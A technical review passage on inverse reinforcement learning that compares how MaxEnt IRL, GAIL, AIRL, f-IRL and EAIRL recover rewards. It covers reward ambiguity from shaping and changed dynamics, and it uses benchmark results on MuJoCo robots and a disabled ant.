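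In the two-action example, where the expert picks A 80% of the time, we can work out what a new learner would do. Suppose we save an ideal discriminator at some point in the old learner's training, and the new learner trains on the fixed reward it gives until it can't improve, either with the entropy bonus that MaxEnt IRL assumes or without it.

| Old learner's share of A at the time of saving | New learner's share of A, with entropy bonus | New learner's share of A, without it |
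|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 100% |
| 70% | 56% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | no preference |
| 90% | 39% | 0% |

A discriminator saved alongside a perfect imitator can't tell the expert from the imitator better than chance, so it gives a new learner no useful reward. The MaxEnt reward is ln 4 higher for A than for B, so a new learner trained with the entropy bonus chooses A 80% of the time, whatever the old learner was doing. Without the bonus, the new learner always picks A, as it would under any reward that favours A. The fitted reward therefore reproduces the expert only when the new policy trains with the same bonus.

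According to Ni and colleagues, the best policy in MaxEnt IRL depends on the reward, so the final reward is enough to recover the policy, whereas the best discriminator in GAIL depends on the policy and loses its meaning without it.

In practice, a discriminator's output is rarely completely flat. In the table-game benchmark KlaskTron-IL, the output still fell as the player moved away from the ball. But the remaining variation reflects how the last policy differed from the expert, and a new policy will differ in other ways.

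### Training a new policy on the saved reward

Ni and colleagues call a reward *stationary* if a policy trained on it from scratch behaves like the expert. To test this, they trained new SAC policies on the rewards learned from one expert trajectory and scored those policies with the true reward. The table gives their returns as fractions of the expert's, next to the earlier scores of the policies that MaxEnt IRL trained alongside its reward.

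| Robot | Policy trained with the reward, MaxEnt IRL | New policy, MaxEnt IRL reward | New policy, f-IRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The retrained policies did as well as the original ones on three robots and much better on Ant. The original Ant scores varied so widely that one of the three runs had probably failed. A run can learn a good reward even if its policy gets stuck, and retraining on that reward would explain the improvement. The paper doesn't specify which runs' rewards it used for retraining, so the improvement may also have come from using rewards from the better runs.

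These results are good, and better than earlier work on neural rewards would suggest. A new controller trained on Finn and colleagues' pouring reward succeeded only 34% of the time, and Gleave and Habryka's AIRL rewards mostly failed to train a new policy. Fu and colleagues attribute such failures to training the reward network against the current policy, which can make it "forget" how it scored the mistakes of earlier, less skilled policies. To reduce the problem, they trained AIRL's discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

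The MaxEnt IRL gradient also compares the expert only with the current learner, so in principle it should have the same weakness. Perhaps the small, infrequent reward updates in Ni and colleagues' version protect it, but nobody has tested that separately.

GAIL was not part of the retraining test, so the case against reusing its discriminator as a reward on these robots rests on theory. AIRL was included only on HalfCheetah, where retraining with its reward produced a return of −0.03. This is weak evidence against reusing AIRL's reward, because AIRL's own policy had reached only 0.19 there.

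### Many rewards for one behaviour

A stationary reward can still look nothing like the true one. The best-known reason is *potential-based shaping*, the kind of reward change that AIRL's h network is meant to absorb. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In RiskyPath, let γ be 0.9, let the halfway point have a potential of 10, and give every other place a potential of zero.

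| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 9 |
| Halfway to goal | 1 | −9 |
| Start to goal by the shortcut | 1 | 1 |
| Start to pit by the shortcut | −100 | −100 |

The safe road's return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped one. The shortcut's average return is −49.5 under both. A learner would therefore rank the two routes the same way under either reward, but someone reading the shaped reward would conclude that the expert likes reaching the halfway point and dislikes going from there to the goal. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping also leaves the randomised policy of MCE IRL unchanged, so assuming a noisy expert doesn't remove this ambiguity.

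Shaping can be useful when a task's own reward is hard to find. Ni and colleagues placed a moving point in one corner of a square room, with a reward of 1 in a tiny region at the opposite corner and decoy rewards of 0.1 in the other two. SAC alone always ended up at a decoy. They then used as potentials rewards that had been learned from an imagined expert that visits all parts of the room equally often. The rewards from MaxEnt IRL and f-IRL rose with distance from the starting corner, which makes sense because the point needs more incentive to reach distant places. The discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX-RKL followed a different pattern, which would not spread the point evenly over the room. With f-IRL's reward as the potential, SAC did better on the real task over a wide range of settings. This experiment directly compares a saved GAIL discriminator with fitted rewards, though on a very simple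 task.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which state-action rewards fit a given policy. If the expert maximises reward plus entropy, with λ as the weight on entropy, every such reward has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and all of them lead to the same policy. The demonstrations, however numerous, carry no information about v. In a grid with 81 squares and four moves per square, the reward has 324 values. The policy supplies 243 independent probabilities, because the four in each square must add up to 1, and 81 values stay free.

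Setting v to zero everywhere leaves λ log π(a | s), the logarithm of the policy scaled by λ. A new learner trained on this reward with the right entropy bonus reproduces the expert perfectly, but the reward describes only how the expert acts and contains no information about goals or pits. GAIL users can also get this stationary reward, without inverse reinforcement learning, by taking the logarithm of the final policy.

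So passing a retraining test alone does not distinguish a method that infers goals from one that copies behaviour. Restricting the reward can help distinguish them. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model had 22 features for the whole road network, so it could not represent separate driving habits for each junction, and Ni and colleagues' reward networks took only the state as input.

### How the assumed noise sets the scale

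Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy earns the most, but, as Gleave and Toyer point out, it does change the randomised policy of MCE IRL. For example, doubling the reward gap between A and B from ln 4 to 2 ln 4 raises the predicted share of A from 80% to 94%. The expert's mistakes therefore determine the scale of the reward, but only if we know how noisy the expert's choices are.

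Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known, but for a person it isn't. The split of 80 to 20 implies a gap of λ ln 4, and the choice of λ makes no difference as long as the learner trains with the same value. It does matter if the rewards change, for example if someone now pays the expert 1 for every choice of B.

| Assumed λ | Inferred gap between A and B | Predicted share of A after the payment |
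|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 71% |

All three versions fit the original 100 choices equally well, and they disagree about whether the expert will still prefer A.

These models also assume that the expert's mistakes follow a particular pattern. In RiskyPath, an expert who took the shortcut one time in ten made a pit worth −100 look fairly mild. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that people's mistakes rarely follow the assumed pattern, so in practice the models are often wrong about the expert. The identifiability theorems describe what perfect data would reveal if the model were right, so they don't cover the errors that a wrong model introduces.

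### When the environment changes

Ambiguity becomes a practical problem when a learner uses the reward in a different environment. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either one the agent returns to S. The reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy is to always choose action a.

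Suppose the reward instead comes one step earlier, with 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and nothing on the way back. Without discounting, this is a shaped version of the true reward and produces the same behaviour. But if the two roads are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent should switch to b to maximise the true reward. An agent that maximises the shifted reward keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 on every trip.

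The failure comes from attaching the reward to the action. If the shifted reward depended on the place reached, with 1 for arriving at A, it would still work after the swap. But a reward that depends on where a step ends has a different weakness when outcomes are random. A learner can infer only the average reward of each action from the expert's choices. For the shortcut in RiskyPath, that average is −49.5, the mean of 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into the pit. A reward of −199 for reaching the goal by the shortcut and +100 for falling into the pit has the same average, so it explains the expert's behaviour just as well. If a landslide then makes the shortcut lead to the pit every time, a learner with this reward will take it.

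Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*. They prove that an MCE policy determines such a reward only up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping. They also prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between training and use, the average reward of an action in the new environment can be anything, however much data we have from the old one. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action don't allow S′-redistribution, but they still have the problem with the swapped roads.

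### What a second environment adds

Observing the expert under other conditions often resolves these ambiguities, which more demonstrations of the same kind can't do. In the example with three places, an expert observed after the swap would switch to b, which rules out a reward attached to action a. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that when λ is known and two experts share a reward but have sufficiently different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. A single policy isn't enough because it mixes the immediate reward of an action with the value of what follows. An expert who cared only about the next step would reveal the immediate reward directly, and comparing a patient expert with an impatient one separates the two parts in a similar way.

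*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shaping to explain what "sufficiently" means here. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. This happens with the swapped roads, where every step out of S leads to A or B and every step from there leads back to S. Adding γ to each step out and subtracting 1 from each step back changes no decision in either version, so even both experts together can't determine that part of the reward.

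Two environments that differ only slightly are also a problem, because the calculation then magnifies small errors in the estimated policies. Cao and colleagues warn that this will often matter in practice.

They also found that one environment is enough if the episode has a fixed length, the reward does not change over time, the value of the final state is known, and the states are connected in a suitable way. On the last step, the expert's choice reflects only the immediate reward and the known final value. Earlier choices then show what the future is worth. This information is mostly absent from the robot benchmarks, where the policies usually ignore the time remaining.

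### AIRL's conditions and their critics

AIRL is designed to solve the problem with one environment by restricting the reward. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must also depend only on the state to be disentangled under all possible transition probabilities.

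They also argue that a state-only reward is enough, under a condition called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds when every state is linked to every other. Suppose the learned reward is a shaped version of the true one. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and a state-only reward can't vary with the action, so every state reachable from s in one step must have the same potential Φ. If all states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere, and shaping only adds a constant.

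Gleave and Toyer show how easily the condition fails, using a grid coloured like a chessboard where every move goes to an adjacent square. Each move changes colour, so white squares are never linked to black ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one leaves the ranking of paths from any given square unchanged. Starting on white, for example, the changes over two steps come to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But if the agent can later stand still, it can stay on a white square and collect the extra 9 at every step. Including the "stay" action during training would have linked all the squares and exposed the error.

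Researchers dispute whether the condition holds on the robot benchmarks. Fu and colleagues state that their environments satisfy it. Ni and colleagues, who use the same theorem to justify f-IRL's reward, call the condition mild and say their environments satisfy it too. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds for MuJoCo or Atari tasks.

They also object that their version of the proof requires deterministic transitions, because with random ones the argument constrains only the average potential of the next states. The proof also requires AIRL to reach its global optimum, which nothing guarantees. And AIRL's discriminator objective matches MCE IRL only without discounting, although people routinely use it with discounting. AIRL's rewards may still succeed in a new environment, but the theorem may not be the reason.

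Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) point out in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a state-only reward also has a drawback. It can't represent a penalty for large torques, which the true reward for a walking robot usually includes.

### Tests in changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. When AIRL learned a reward that depended only on the state, it recovered the true reward up to a constant. After they changed the transitions, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while one trained on AIRL's state-action reward barely beat random choice.

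Two further tests used physical tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall moved and blocked the demonstrated route. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently, because the state-action rewards encouraged the point to follow the old path. In the other, the demonstrations came from a healthy four-legged ant, and the test used an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. The disabled ant couldn't run sideways as the healthy one did, so it had to turn and crawl.

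Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test with MaxEnt IRL and their own method. They reported these returns:

| What transfers to the disabled ant | Return |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 |
| AIRL's reward | 130.3 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

The GAIL and AIRL figures in the table come from Fu and colleagues, whose paper gives −58.8 for GAIL on the ant. The −29.9 is GAIL's score in their maze. The figure for the true reward also matches theirs, which they obtained with TRPO, while MaxEnt IRL's new policy was trained with SAC. MaxEnt IRL's 46% of the true-reward return therefore compares results from two different reinforcement learning algorithms, and that difference could easily explain its 15-point lead over AIRL. Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on this task and couldn't match its published score. The 232.5 they report for f-IRL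 with up to 50 demonstrations is the best seed, not an average.

Correcting GAIL's score makes the method look worse, so the ranking doesn't change. A more important problem with the comparison is that GAIL's policy was applied to the disabled ant unchanged, while the other methods trained a new policy there. A policy never trained with two legs will naturally do badly. One could argue that this shows the advantage of recovering a reward, since GAIL doesn't provide one for training a new policy.

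Training on the disabled ant is not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also trained new policies on rewards from the version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories, and these scored −44.8 and −43.4, little better than GAIL's unchanged policy. Running GAIL again on the disabled ant, with the old demonstrations and a discriminator that receives only the states, would show how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from the chance to adapt, but neither team tried it.

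Qureshi and colleagues reran AIRL's two physical tests with five seeds and added their own method, EAIRL. EAIRL is also adversarial but includes *empowerment*, an estimate of how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens next.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action | −19.3 | 46.1 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.1 | 175.5 |
| EAIRL, state-action | −7.0 | 348.4 |
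| True reward | −5.0 | 432.7 |

State-only AIRL reached 41% of the true-reward return on the ant here, the same share as in the original paper, although the absolute numbers differ. That is a surprisingly good replication given AIRL's record. The disabled ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, which Qureshi and colleagues attribute to the missing torque penalty.

EAIRL did better with a reward that depends on actions. This is consistent with the theorem about disentangled rewards, which assumes a state-only true reward and covers every possible change of transitions. The test used only one change, and its true reward included a penalty on actions. Still, the result weakens the case for always using state-only rewards. It also shows that an adversarial method can recover a reward worth reusing, so whether a method does so doesn't depend simply on whether it is MaxEnt IRL or adversarial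 imitation.

### Why single-task scores cannot show the difference

All the rewards that fit an MCE expert perfectly lead to the same policy in the training environment. A single-task benchmark scores only that policy, so the true reward, a shaped version of it and the logarithm of the expert's policy all get the same score. Skalse and colleagues describe this as tolerance to ambiguity, which is harmless when every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Nearly all the ambiguity that demonstrations leave is harmless when training a policy for the original environment, but perhaps very little of it is harmless when the environment changes.

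Restricting the reward to states makes the original task harder to imitate but can make the reward easier to reuse, so a method with a lower imitation score can recover a more reusable reward. Qureshi and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard ant, with 20 demonstrations, and on the disabled one.

| Method | Standard ant, policy from training | Disabled ant, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 738.7 | not tested |
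| AIRL, state-action | 645.9 | 46.1 |
| AIRL, state-only | 271.3 | 175.5 |
| EAIRL | 641.1 | 348.4 |

State-only AIRL got less than half the return of state-action AIRL on the standard ant, but nearly four times as much on an ant with two disabled legs. EAIRL and state-action AIRL performed almost equally on the standard ant, but their rewards differed by a factor of more than seven on the disabled ant.
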